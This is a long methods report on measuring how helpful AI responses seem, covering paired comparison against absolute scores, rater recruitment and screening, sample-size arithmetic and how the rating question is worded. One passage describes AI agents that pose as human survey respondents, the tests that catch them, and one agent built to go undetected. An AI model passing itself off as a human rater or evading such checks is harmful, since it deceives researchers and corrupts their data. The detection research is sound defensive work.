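# Measuring the Perceived Helpfulness of AI Responses with Human and Model Raters

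## What perceived helpfulness is and how paired comparison measures it

Perceived helpfulness is how well an AI response seems, to the person reading it, to serve the need behind the prompt. Developers measure it because most of what people ask an assistant for, such as a condolence letter, has no answer key that a program could use to mark the response. Instead, they show someone a response pair, meaning two answers to the same prompt, and ask which is more helpful. They repeat this over many prompts and many people. The share of comparisons that one system wins is its win rate. Because people are slow and expensive, developers often add votes from a judge model, a language model that they prompt or train to rate responses in place of a person. In this report, "rater" means either a person or a judge model.

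### Seeming helpful and being helpful

A user asks for help understanding how a US presidential election works. One response apologises, admits to not knowing and suggests Google. Another explains the Electoral College in a few tidy paragraphs but says there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 votes to win. The real numbers are 538 and 270. People wrote both responses for a test set that labels the apology as better. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested the pair on models they had trained to predict crowdworkers' choices, and the models scored the faulty explanation far higher. The pair was unlike the models' training data, so this doesn't settle how people would vote, but a reader who doesn't know the real numbers would plausibly pick the explanation.

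For that reader, the explanation has more perceived helpfulness. It is less correct than the apology, which contains nothing false. The two are about equally harmless, since neither insults anyone or assists with anything dangerous. Perceived helpfulness differs from general liking, because a reader can find the apology modest and pleasant but get no help from it. Liking can also fall for reasons unrelated to helpfulness. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that, in discussions of opinions, users rated an assistant with an objective persona about 0.6 points lower on a five-point satisfaction scale than a baseline assistant.

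Actual benefit is what the response does for the user. A pupil who writes "250" in a civics test loses the mark, while one who follows the advice in the apology and searches probably gets it. Perceived helpfulness and actual benefit can also differ in practice. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026), participants rated a general-purpose AI more helpful than a tutoring tool for software testing, but there was no statistically significant gain in how many requirements their tests covered.

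Readers infer helpfulness from the text of a response, including features that have little to do with its substance. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed a public dataset called PRISM, in which 1,396 people scored 29,347 responses from 1 to 100. Length, formatting and refusal language were associated with the scores at least as strongly as the researchers' text-based proxies for qualities such as factuality and helpfulness. Those proxies are crude, so the comparison somewhat understates the role of the qualities themselves. Still, we cannot tell from a high rating alone what the reader was responding to.

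### History: two definitions from 2022

Two papers from early 2022 did much to establish this way of collecting judgments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 retrained on human rankings. About 40 contractors did the labelling. Their written instructions defined a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task, which includes answering the question they meant to ask and not rambling. The contractors prioritized helpfulness when labelling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness above it in the final evaluations, so the paper's headline win rates measure more than helpfulness. Contractors in the training group agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group that had produced no training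 data agreed 77.3% of the time.

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, though they did warn them that lying isn't helpful. The earlier paper on which both teams drew, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), describes a helpful AI only briefly, as one that makes a clear attempt at the task and doesn't waste words. The Anthropic team did not expect crowdworkers to check many facts, and the workers often preferred responses that contained dead web links. Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of a sample of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues called this poor, and it looks worse given that they had already dropped every pair on which a worker expressed only the weakest preference. Leaving "helpful" undefined may have contributed to the gap between this figure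 and OpenAI's, but the gap could have several causes, because OpenAI compared contractors with each other and Anthropic compared researchers with crowdworkers, on different prompts.

### Whose perception, which prompts, and against what

A claim that the candidate system is more helpful must also state who read the responses, which prompts were used and which system it was compared with, because changing any of these can change the result.

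In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, roughly twice the difference for ethnic or political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over; in Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older. Students' ratings, however precise, may therefore not show how helpful pensioners would find an assistant. It also matters whether the rater wrote the prompt. The InstructGPT contractors had not, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that contractors could misjudge what the user wanted.

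Prompts can matter even more. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.1 with the older GPT-4o on short programming problems, using judge models that voted from a beginner's viewpoint. GPT-5.1 won 9% of the comparisons with the original benchmark wording, 8% with a neutral rewording, and 94% when the same problems were rewritten to suit a beginner. Only six people helped to check the judges, and their check was inconclusive on the rewritten prompts, so the judges may account for some of the difference. Still, a bare exercise and a learner's request call for different answers, so a result from one is weak evidence about the other.

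A model's win rate also depends on which model it is compared with. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prefix in 71%. The win rate between two models also can't always be inferred from their results against a third. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), where GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo would be expected to beat Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but it won 72% of the time. That discrepancy is small, but the same paper finds that rankings against one fixed comparator depend heavily on which comparator the researcher picks.

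Suppose a company is considering replacing its current assistant with a new one. It wants to know how helpful its current users would find the responses, so it samples 200 prompts from what they ask. It compares the new assistant with the current one because it is deciding whether to switch. Each system answers every prompt once, and five raters judge each of the 200 pairs, for a total of 1,000 votes. The company uses forced choice, which means raters cannot declare a tie.

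### One comparison, from prompt to vote

Suppose one of the 200 prompts asks how to get rid of the smell in gym shoes. *HELM Instruct*, a 2024 evaluation framework by Zhang, Mai and colleagues, includes two answers to this question that we can use as an example. The current assistant gives the first, which suggests in two sentences washing the shoes with mild detergent and letting them air dry, or using a deodoriser. The candidate gives the second, which lists seven steps under separate headings, including using baking soda and leaving the shoes in the freezer overnight.

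The company's software stores both answers. It shows each rater the prompt with the two answers side by side beneath it, omitting the systems' names and randomly choosing which answer goes on the left. The rater reads both and clicks the one that seems more helpful. The software then saves one row with the prompt's number, the rater's number, the candidate's side and the side the rater clicked. If the two sides match, the row is a vote for the candidate. Four more raters judge the same pair without seeing one another's choices, and the final count might be three votes to two.

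A paired comparison doesn't record why a rater preferred one response. Someone who has already tried washing the shoes may prefer the response that suggests baking soda, while someone in a hurry may prefer the two-sentence response.

In other designs, people rate responses to their own questions. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, each participant chose a topic and typed into a single box that sent the same message to two unnamed models. After at least three exchanges, the participant compared the models on five questions, with a tie allowed on each. Each conversation happens only once, so nobody can check whether a second reader would have voted the same way. The company's stored pairs allow that check, but their raters may never have needed an answer to the question in the prompt.

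Participants in that study called a tie in only 10% of comparisons when asked to name an overall winner, but in 65% when the question was about trust, ethics and safety. Forcing a choice would therefore make a modest share of votes nearly random on the overall question, and most of them on the trust question. Such votes add noise but don't favour either system, as long as the order of the responses is random.

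### Paired choices and absolute scores

The alternative to a paired choice is an absolute score. In *HELM Instruct*, a rater sees one response at a time and scores it from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria, which are helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. Zhang and colleagues object to purely relative results because a model can rank high on a leaderboard without readers knowing whether it makes things up in 1% of its answers or in half of them. In their own scores for four models, many models had nearly full marks for understandability, and the lowest marks were for helpfulness and conciseness. Paired votes between those models could not have shown that all of them had room to improve on the same two criteria.

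The same limit applies to the company. Even if all 400 of its stored responses were useless, five raters per pair would produce 1,000 votes and a win rate. An easy win over the current assistant may mean that the candidate is excellent or that the current assistant is very poor. A candidate that wins half the votes may still be very good, if users already love the current assistant.

In return, paired choice is more sensitive. A rater who would give both gym-shoe answers a 4 may still prefer one when they are side by side. Raters also don't need to agree on what a 4 means, because a harsh rater is harsh on both answers. With single scores, these differences between raters affect the result. *HELM Instruct* collected scores from four sets of raters, two of crowdworkers and two of judge models, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The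 two formats can also be combined. PRISM participants scored up to four answers to the same prompt, and the median gap between their highest and lowest score in a conversation was 52 points out of 100, so absolute scores can spread out well when a rater has several answers to compare.

The one direct test here gives little support to the common assumption that paired choices are also more reliable. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge 720 items from Anthropic's dataset in both formats, at different times. Agreement between students, corrected for chance, was similar, at 0.40 for paired choices and 0.38 for preferences worked out from single scores. A student's scores implied the same verdict as that student's own paired choice only 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved "no preference"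 on one side, and outright reversals came to about 12%. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the two formats may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. People may instead be inconsistent about close calls, and the experiment cannot fully separate these explanations.

For a decision between two systems, paired comparison still seems the better fit, because raters compare the two directly, as the company has to. If the company also needs to know whether the winner is good enough to release, it needs to collect absolute scores as well. Ouyang and colleagues did this by having contractors score each response from 1 to 7 before ranking it.

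### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when the same rater or a different one repeats it. Single votes are not very reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same response pairs twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called a response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The group was small, and raters could also answer "about the same" the second time, which lowers both numbers. Even so, one rater's slight preference on one pair is weak evidence, which is a good reason to collect 1,000 votes.

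Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure. Random error lowers reliability, but systematic error can lower validity without affecting reliability. If all five raters always chose the longer answer, they would agree perfectly with one another and with their own earlier choices, but the company would be measuring length instead of helpfulness.

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) offers a way to locate such failures, borrowed from political science. A researcher starts with a loose everyday concept, turns it into an explicit definition, builds an instrument to measure it and applies the instrument to get data. In the company's case these are the ordinary idea of helpfulness, the definition of perceived helpfulness, the rating page with its scoring rule, and the 1,000 votes. Validity can leak away at any step. *Neither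 Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of judge models, lists seven kinds of evidence for validity, and two of them bear most directly on the company's test. Convergent validity means that a measurement correlates with other measurements of the same thing. Predictive validity means that it predicts outcomes that ought to follow from it. They correspond to two questions:

1. Do the ratings capture what the intended users perceive? The raters did not write the prompts and may differ from the users in age, knowledge or patience. One check is to compare their votes with votes from the users themselves.

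2. Does that perception track actual benefit? Here the company needs outcomes, such as whether the shoes stopped smelling or the pupil passed the test. Adding raters does not help. A thousand readers who don't know how many electors there are would only establish, with great precision, that the wrong explanation seems more helpful.

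## Recruiting and screening the raters

The company wants to know what its current users would find helpful, but it will probably pay other people to cast most of the 1,000 votes. It can choose from crowdworkers, trained staff from a data-labelling vendor, subject experts, and users who vote on answers to their own prompts. These groups notice different faults, find different answers helpful, and cost very different amounts.

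### Four pools of raters

Crowdworkers do short paid tasks on websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). At $12 an hour, and assuming three minutes per vote, 1,000 votes would take 50 hours and cost $600 before the website's fee. Crowdworkers can tell whether an answer is clear and on topic, and most have experience with everyday problems such as smelly shoes, but few can tell whether a drug dose or a tax rule is correct. Their votes show how a response strikes general readers, though only those who do online tasks for money.

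Vendor staff work for longer, with training and supervision. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, hired 3,603 people in five countries through a data-labelling platform to build a preference dataset called Community Alignment. They paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, so the company's 50 hours would cost $1,400 to $4,500 at those rates. Every worker went through a training phase. Training helps people notice what the instructions tell them to look for, such as a dead link or an ignored request. It also makes them less like users, who have never read the instructions, so their ratings partly reflect the company's own idea of helpfulness.

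Experts catch errors that other readers miss. Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset used specialists for some subjects, and OpenAI's GDPval benchmark had professionals judge work from their own fields. Experts usually cost the most, and they may need longer than three minutes if they check what they read. A political scientist would reject the explanation of the Electoral College that gave the wrong number of electors, but the pupil who asked the question might still find it helpful. The expert's vote is therefore better evidence of actual benefit than the pupil's, but worse evidence of what the pupil perceives.

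Users who vote on their own prompts know what they wanted, and they often vote without pay because they needed the answer anyway. But they are poorly placed to catch factual errors, since people tend to ask about things they don't know, and only some users vote.

Crowdworkers who resemble the company's users seem the best main pool for its purpose. The company should add experts for prompts where a plausible-sounding mistake could do damage, and report their votes separately, because an average of the two groups would not describe either group's judgment.

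### The person who asked and the person who guesses

*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make models more helpful on sensitive requests, used a safety test that includes the prompt "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" One model declined and then explained how to dismiss employees lawfully. A manager who had typed this would know at once whether the answer was useful, but a third-party rater has to guess whether the writer was a manager, someone joking or someone dangerous, and the rater's vote depends on that guess.

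Even with ordinary prompts, raters have to guess facts about the user. The person asking about gym shoes knows whether they own a freezer and what they have already tried, but a rater fills in these facts from their own life. When five raters split three to two, they may agree about what each user would want but have imagined different users. The company can reduce the guesswork by showing raters earlier messages from the conversation, if users have agreed to that.

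Paid participants who write their own prompts know what they meant to ask, but they may not need the answer. Petrova and colleagues let people choose a topic, and a model later classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking and 2.4% as technical assistance. Sport was the second most common subject, after health. People paid £9 an hour to talk to an assistant for 15 minutes may choose different topics from people who open one because they are stuck.

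### Arena's volunteers

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, has the largest pool of people who vote on answers to their own prompts. The public website began as a research project at Berkeley in 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the voting process. A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can vote straight away or keep chatting first, and can choose one model, a tie, or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Visitors get free access to leading models in return.

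By January 2024, Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, puts the total at more than 10 million by June 2026. Arena also sells analyses of its users' judgments to AI developers and other businesses, a service that had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

No paid study comes close to this volume, and the voters chose their own prompts. Chiang and colleagues also report that the votes agree well with those of experts, which is evidence that the voters are competent but not that they are typical. In the 2024 data, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, while Spanish, French, German, Russian and Japanese each had less than 2%. Visitors must let the site publish their conversations, which probably keeps away people with a medical worry or a confidential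 contract. People who have never thought of comparing two chatbots are presumably rare there too. In November 2026, Arena's home page listed six suggested tasks for newcomers, all about building websites, apps or games.

Petrova and colleagues object that Arena's voters are anonymous and select themselves. They work for Prolific, which sells an alternative, but the objection is sound. If Arena's voters are younger than the company's own users, for example, the company can't correct for this by giving older voters more weight, because it doesn't know anyone's age. Arena's votes also tend to follow short conversations. The average conversation in the 2024 data had 1.3 turns, compared with a median of six in Petrova and colleagues' study.

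### How much the choice of people changes the result

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports 8,011 conversations with 21 models, held by 1,500 people from 75 countries who were recruited through Prolific in 2023. Age, gender, religion and birthplace had some statistically significant links with the topics people raised, but people of many kinds raised every topic. In a survey beforehand, participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important in a model, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed widely about whether a model needed to align with their values (average 54, standard deviation 26). So a change of raters should matter most for prompts that touch on values.

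Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this with a common set of 60 everyday prompts. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and chose among four responses to each, three of which the researchers had picked to differ in values. In their hypothetical example, a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" could get an answer that appeals to faith or a secular one. Preferences varied a lot within every country. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English, and the models' answers matched the values of only 41% of the participants.

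The survey shows that people disagree when responses differ in ways that matter to them, but not how often they disagree about ordinary pairs of responses. In 60% to 80% of cases, four answers from the same model included none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards "survival values" (economic and physical security). If both of the company's assistants give a secular answer, a religious rater can't show what they would have preferred. A diverse group of raters might then agree closely, and the company could wrongly conclude that all its users are content.

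Petrova and colleagues' HUMAINE study comes closest to the company's own comparison. It recruited separately from 22 overlapping groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Age moved models' ranks about twice as far as politics or ethnicity did, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older people in both countries. Older people also declared more ties, 12.5% against 9.7%. Because participants wrote their own prompts, the differences by age may really be differences in topic. If older people ask more about health, a model that is good on health will rank higher with them even if old and young have the same taste. The Community Alignment survey avoids this problem by fixing the prompts, but it doesn't rank models.

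The company needs to correct for such differences whatever their cause. Suppose that half its users are over 55, but only 10% of its raters are. Younger raters prefer the candidate 60% of the time and older ones 40%. The raw win rate is 58%, so the company switches. If it weights each age group by its share of users, the win rate is 50%, and it has no reason to switch. Petrova and colleagues weighted their results this way, using census data. But with only 10% of raters over 55, half of the weighted result would depend on about 100 votes, so it is better to recruit enough older raters at the start.

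### Screening

In *SHARD*, Manoranjan and colleagues tested whether people agreed with their judge model by posting two responses to each of 50 randomly drawn prompts on MTurk. They admitted only workers from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand who had at least 5,000 approved tasks, and paid them $12 an hour. Three workers judged each pair without knowing which system had written which response, and could choose either response or a tie.

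The country limit is a rough way to get fluent English, and it narrows whose perception the votes represent. The 5,000 approvals show that earlier clients accepted the person's work, but many clients approve nearly everything, and people who have done 5,000 tasks may have learned to do them fast. The votes weren't random, since the three workers each chose a different label on only one of the 50 pairs, and random clicking would produce about 11 such pairs. But the protocol description mentions no test of whether people read the responses.

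Researchers commonly screen raters with three tests. In a qualification test, candidates judge some practice pairs of responses before they get paid work. An attention check is an instruction hidden in the task, such as "choose the left response here". A known-answer item is a pair in which one response is indisputably better, for instance because the other answers a different question.

Known-answer items are the most useful of these for paired votes, because they look like the real task. A single item is weak evidence of care, since someone clicking at random gets it right half the time. With five items and no mistakes allowed, a random clicker passes 3% of the time, but a careful rater who gets one item in 20 wrong fails 23% of the time. With ten items and two mistakes allowed, the random clicker passes 5% of the time and the careful rater 99%. For someone judging only 20 real pairs, ten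 extra items would increase the work by half, so the company might put most of them in the qualification test.

The screening items must not test taste. If the company treated the seven-step gym-shoe answer as correct, it would reject everyone who likes short answers and be left with raters who prefer long ones.

Petrova and colleagues used a model to detect one-word messages, pasted repetition and other signs of low effort, and to warn participants as they chatted. Participants with three warnings had to leave, which removed less than 1.6% of the sample. Warnings seem fairer than silent rejection, since people don't always write short messages out of laziness.

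### Raters who ask a language model

These screens have a serious gap because they can miss raters who use AI. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* addresses this problem, which is newer than the inattention that attention checks were built to catch. A language model follows hidden instructions easily and would pass most known-answer items too. Strict screening may even favour raters who paste each pair into a chatbot.

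Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, described a program that completed surveys coherently and passed the usual checks. Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, answered that finishing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping up a false identity on a platform that tracks accounts and devices. They also complained that Westwood had withheld the program's code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Prolific then funded a study, which Retraction Watch described in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 from MTurk. Westwood objected that outsiders couldn't check the work because Prolific had not released the detector.

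Better evidence arrived in October 2026. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person and on several AI agents, which are programs that can operate a web browser. Five tests worked well. They looked for inhuman typing patterns, correct answers to questions that are too hard for people, obedience to invisible text (in two versions) and suspicious browser behaviour. At least one of the five flagged every commercial agent running on simple instructions, but only 2.4% of the people. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms:

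| Platform | Respondents who failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Samples were small, at 76 to 205 people per platform, so the ranking of the middle platforms is uncertain. Prolific's figure wasn't statistically distinguishable from that of the people tested in person. A person who looks up answers and pastes them can also fail, so a failure doesn't prove that an agent took the survey. One designer who knew the tests in advance built an agent that the tests never detected, though it cost $6.23 per survey to earn $1. MTurk looks bad in both studies, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. SHARD's 5,000-task rule may have kept out the worst accounts, but its protocol had no way to detect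 any that got through.

These tests mostly catch AI agents that complete the whole task. People who use a model for only part of it are harder to detect and probably more common. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier estimates that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used a model for writing tasks and that 34% of Prolific participants admitted using one for open-ended questions. Asking people not to use a model helps only partly. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which up to 24% used one despite being asked not to.

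All of these figures come from writing tasks, whereas a paired vote needs only a click. Consulting a chatbot is more work than reading two short answers about shoes, but it may be less work than reading two long answers about tax law, so the rate of chatbot use could vary a lot between prompts. A click also leaves almost no evidence of whether the rater used a chatbot. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had noticed model use. The most common clues were unusually fast completion and an AI-like writing style, which can't be checked in a vote. The company could ask each rater to type a reason for a few of their votes, which would let it study their typing, and it could record when raters copy the responses. Neither method would prove whether a rater used a chatbot for a particular vote.

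A small share of votes copied from a chatbot can change the decision. If people prefer the candidate 50% of the time, a popular chatbot prefers it 70% of the time, and one vote in five comes from the chatbot, the win rate rises to 54%. More raters won't correct this, because raters who consult the same chatbot add copies of one opinion. Copied votes also spoil any later test of a judge model against people. With the same share of copied votes, a judge that agrees with real human votes 70% of the time and with chatbot votes 95% of the time would appear to agree with people 75% of the time.

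### More prompts or more raters per prompt

The company could use its 1,000 votes on 200 prompts with five raters each, or on 1,000 prompts with one rater each. The better choice depends on how much prompts differ from one another and how much raters disagree on the same prompt.

If every suitable rater judged each pair of responses, perhaps 90% would prefer the candidate on one prompt and 40% on another. Let *B* be the variance of these shares between prompts, and *W* the average variance of single votes within a prompt. With *n* prompts and *k* raters on each, all chosen at random, the variance of the measured win rate is about (*B* + *W*/*k*)/*n*. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured win rate and the true one. Adding raters per prompt shrinks only the *W* term, while adding prompts shrinks both terms.

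For example, suppose that two raters agree on 70% of pairs, slightly less often than OpenAI's contractors did. The chance that two raters agree is 1 − 2*W*, so *W* is 0.15. When the win rate is near 50%, *B* and *W* add up to 0.25, so *B* is 0.10.

| Prompts | Raters per prompt | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.4 |

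One rater per prompt would always be best for estimating the win rate if votes were the only cost. But the company also pays to prepare prompts, because they come from real users and an employee has to remove names and other private details from each one. If preparing a prompt costs *c* and a vote costs *r*, the most precise design for a given budget has about √((*W*/*B*) × (*c*/*r*)) raters per prompt. A three-minute vote at $12 an hour costs $0.60. At that rate, the company should use five raters per prompt if preparing a prompt costs about $10. If preparation costs $1, it should use one or two raters and many more prompts.

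The company needs several raters per prompt to measure agreement, or to tell a prompt that divides people from one on which a single rater made a mistake. Recent datasets differ in how many people rate each prompt. PRISM has one person per prompt because all participants wrote their own. Community Alignment has at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts, to show how preferences vary, and also lets participants write prompts, to cover more of what people ask. The company could similarly assign one or two raters to most prompts and five or more to a random subset.

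The number of different raters also matters. Five people could each judge all 200 pairs, or 50 people could each judge 20. Both designs give 1,000 votes and five raters per pair. But suppose raters have personal leanings, such as a liking for lists, that typically shift the win rate in their own votes by ten points up or down. The standard error would then be about 5.1 points with five people and about 2.9 with 50. Recruiting and screening 50 people takes more work, but for this company it would improve the estimate more than collecting twice as many votes from the same five people would.

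## Writing the instructions and the rating question

A careful rater who is asked "Which answer is more helpful?" will soon wonder whether to check the facts and what to do if neither answer is any good. If the company's instructions don't cover these points, raters will each make their own decisions.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia built its HelpSteer3 dataset. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries or regions judged over 40,000 response pairs, with three to five people judging each pair. Raters of science prompts needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed work experience in software engineering, and raters of non-English prompts had to be fluent in the language.

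For each pair, a rater first decided whether to rate the prompt. The guidelines excluded several kinds of prompt, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice. The rater then scored each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and wrote 50 to 250 words to justify each helpfulness score. After this, the rater compared the two responses on a six-grade scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or chose "Neither response is valid", and explained the choice in 10 to 50 words. Nvidia encouraged raters to search the web but forbade them to use language models.

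Raters who followed these rules wrote at least 110 words about each pair before submitting it, so they studied the answers more closely than most users do.

### One question or several

The simplest design asks one overall question and lets the rater weigh accuracy against brevity or tone. Separate scores for criteria such as clarity and completeness would help to explain why a candidate loses. But someone has to choose how to weight those scores to decide a winner, and that choice can change the result. The candidate's seven-step answer about gym shoes would probably win on completeness, and the two-sentence answer on brevity. If the company weights both equally, the pair is a tie. If it doubles the weight of completeness, the candidate wins with the same ratings.

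Questions about criteria can also affect a later overall vote. In one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people compared short paths through a simple computer game, and some saw a statistic beside each path, such as the points it had earned. Nobody told them to use the statistic, but their choices moved towards it. A rater who has just scored two answers for completeness may likewise give completeness more weight than a user would. The company can avoid this by asking the overall question first and adding questions about criteria afterwards, on a sample of pairs.

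### What "helpful" means to the rater

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that "helpful" covers several concepts. One rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Asking the same people twice won't reveal the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. They conclude that disagreement about what the word means calls for a better question, whereas disagreement about values may call for methods that preserve it.

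That division works less well for perceived helpfulness, because users also differ in what they want from help. A grieving user who finds the warmer answer more helpful is using the word correctly. The company needs raters who interpret "helpful" as its users do, even if they don't all interpret it the same way.

The wording of the question can still bias a vote. Suppose the company asks "Which is more helpful?" about the gym-shoe answers. A rater may judge the content, count the baking soda and the freezer as extra help, and choose the candidate's seven steps. If the company asks "Which would you rather receive?", the same rater may imagine having smelly shoes and five minutes to spare, and choose the current assistant's two sentences. The second wording also allows raters to vote for reasons that have little to do with help. Someone with a weak business plan might rather receive praise,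 while recognising that criticism would be more helpful.

One experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* varied only the question. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes shifted choices slightly towards paths that earned more points immediately. The question about decision-making had no statistically significant effect. The experiment shows that wording can matter, but each group had nine people judging paths on a grid, so we can't infer how much wording would matter for written answers.

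The company can test this itself by having five raters answer each version of the question for 40 pairs, which gives 200 votes per version. If two raters agree on 70% of pairs, as in the earlier calculation, the difference between the two win rates would have a standard error of about four percentage points. The test would probably detect a ten-point shift but could easily miss a five-point shift.

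### When criteria conflict

HelpSteer3's raters put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. They used length and complexity of language only to separate responses that were otherwise equal. The guidelines illustrate correctness with a question about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names England. Raters should prefer the first, even though it has more mistakes, because the user asked for the winner.

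*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same team, used a different order, with following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Suppose a user asks for a three-day plan for Rome in a table. One response supplies the table but sends the user to a museum on the day it closes, and the other is accurate but written as prose. Under the older order, the table should win because a requested format counts as an instruction, but the newer order lets a rater choose the prose if they find it more useful overall.

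Rules like these suit a developer that wants to train a model towards a particular standard. They are less suitable for measuring what users perceive, because users apply their own priorities. A developer that also cares about safety can ask about it separately.

### How strong a preference

A graded scale records how strongly a rater prefers one response, which a simple choice between two responses does not. HelpSteer2 uses "slightly better" for differences that are minor or a matter of taste. In its example of "much better", the user wanted a list marked with lower-case letters, and the worse response used capitals and also claimed that exercise increases oxygen emissions.

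Scoring votes by strength of preference can reverse the result. Suppose the candidate wins 60% of votes, always by "slightly better", and loses the other 40%, always by "much better". It wins on vote count, but if the company scores a slight preference as 1 and a strong one as 3, the candidate's average is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and it loses. This scoring assumes that one strong preference is worth three slight ones, and that all raters mean the same thing by "much".

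HelpSteer3 gives a reason to doubt that they do. Nvidia hired raters through two vendors, and the overall verdicts had different shapes:

| Data | Vendor | Source of prompts | Most common verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat | One response is "better" (two peaks) |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | One response is "better" (two peaks) |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near a tie (one peak) |
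| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near a tie (one peak) |

Wang and colleagues suggest two explanations for the contrast within HelpSteer3. Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give strong judgments. Alternatively, the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less. Those prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023, when models were weaker and users may have made simpler requests.

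Neither explanation fits the whole table. Scale AI's raters also produced the single peak in HelpSteer2, and the code prompts came from ShareGPT but their ratings have two peaks. Good and bad answers may differ more sharply on code prompts, and the guidelines changed between the two datasets. A peak near a tie also doesn't prove that individual raters hedged, because each verdict is an average in which opposite slight preferences cancel out. Until the cause is known, the company shouldn't compare strengths of preference between vendors. Comparing which answer raters preferred is safer, since cautious and bold raters who prefer the same answer will both choose it.

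### Ties and pairs with no good answer

In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues left out the tie option to make raters choose a side and look harder at small differences. Some raters still wrote in their reasons that the responses were equal. Among pairs whose responses had the same helpfulness score, 45.5% showed a consistent preference for one side, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that comparison picks up finer differences. Chance could explain much of this, since three raters choosing at random between the two "slightly better" grades would all pick the same side a quarter of the time. With four or five raters, this would happen more often because the team kept only the three most similar votes.

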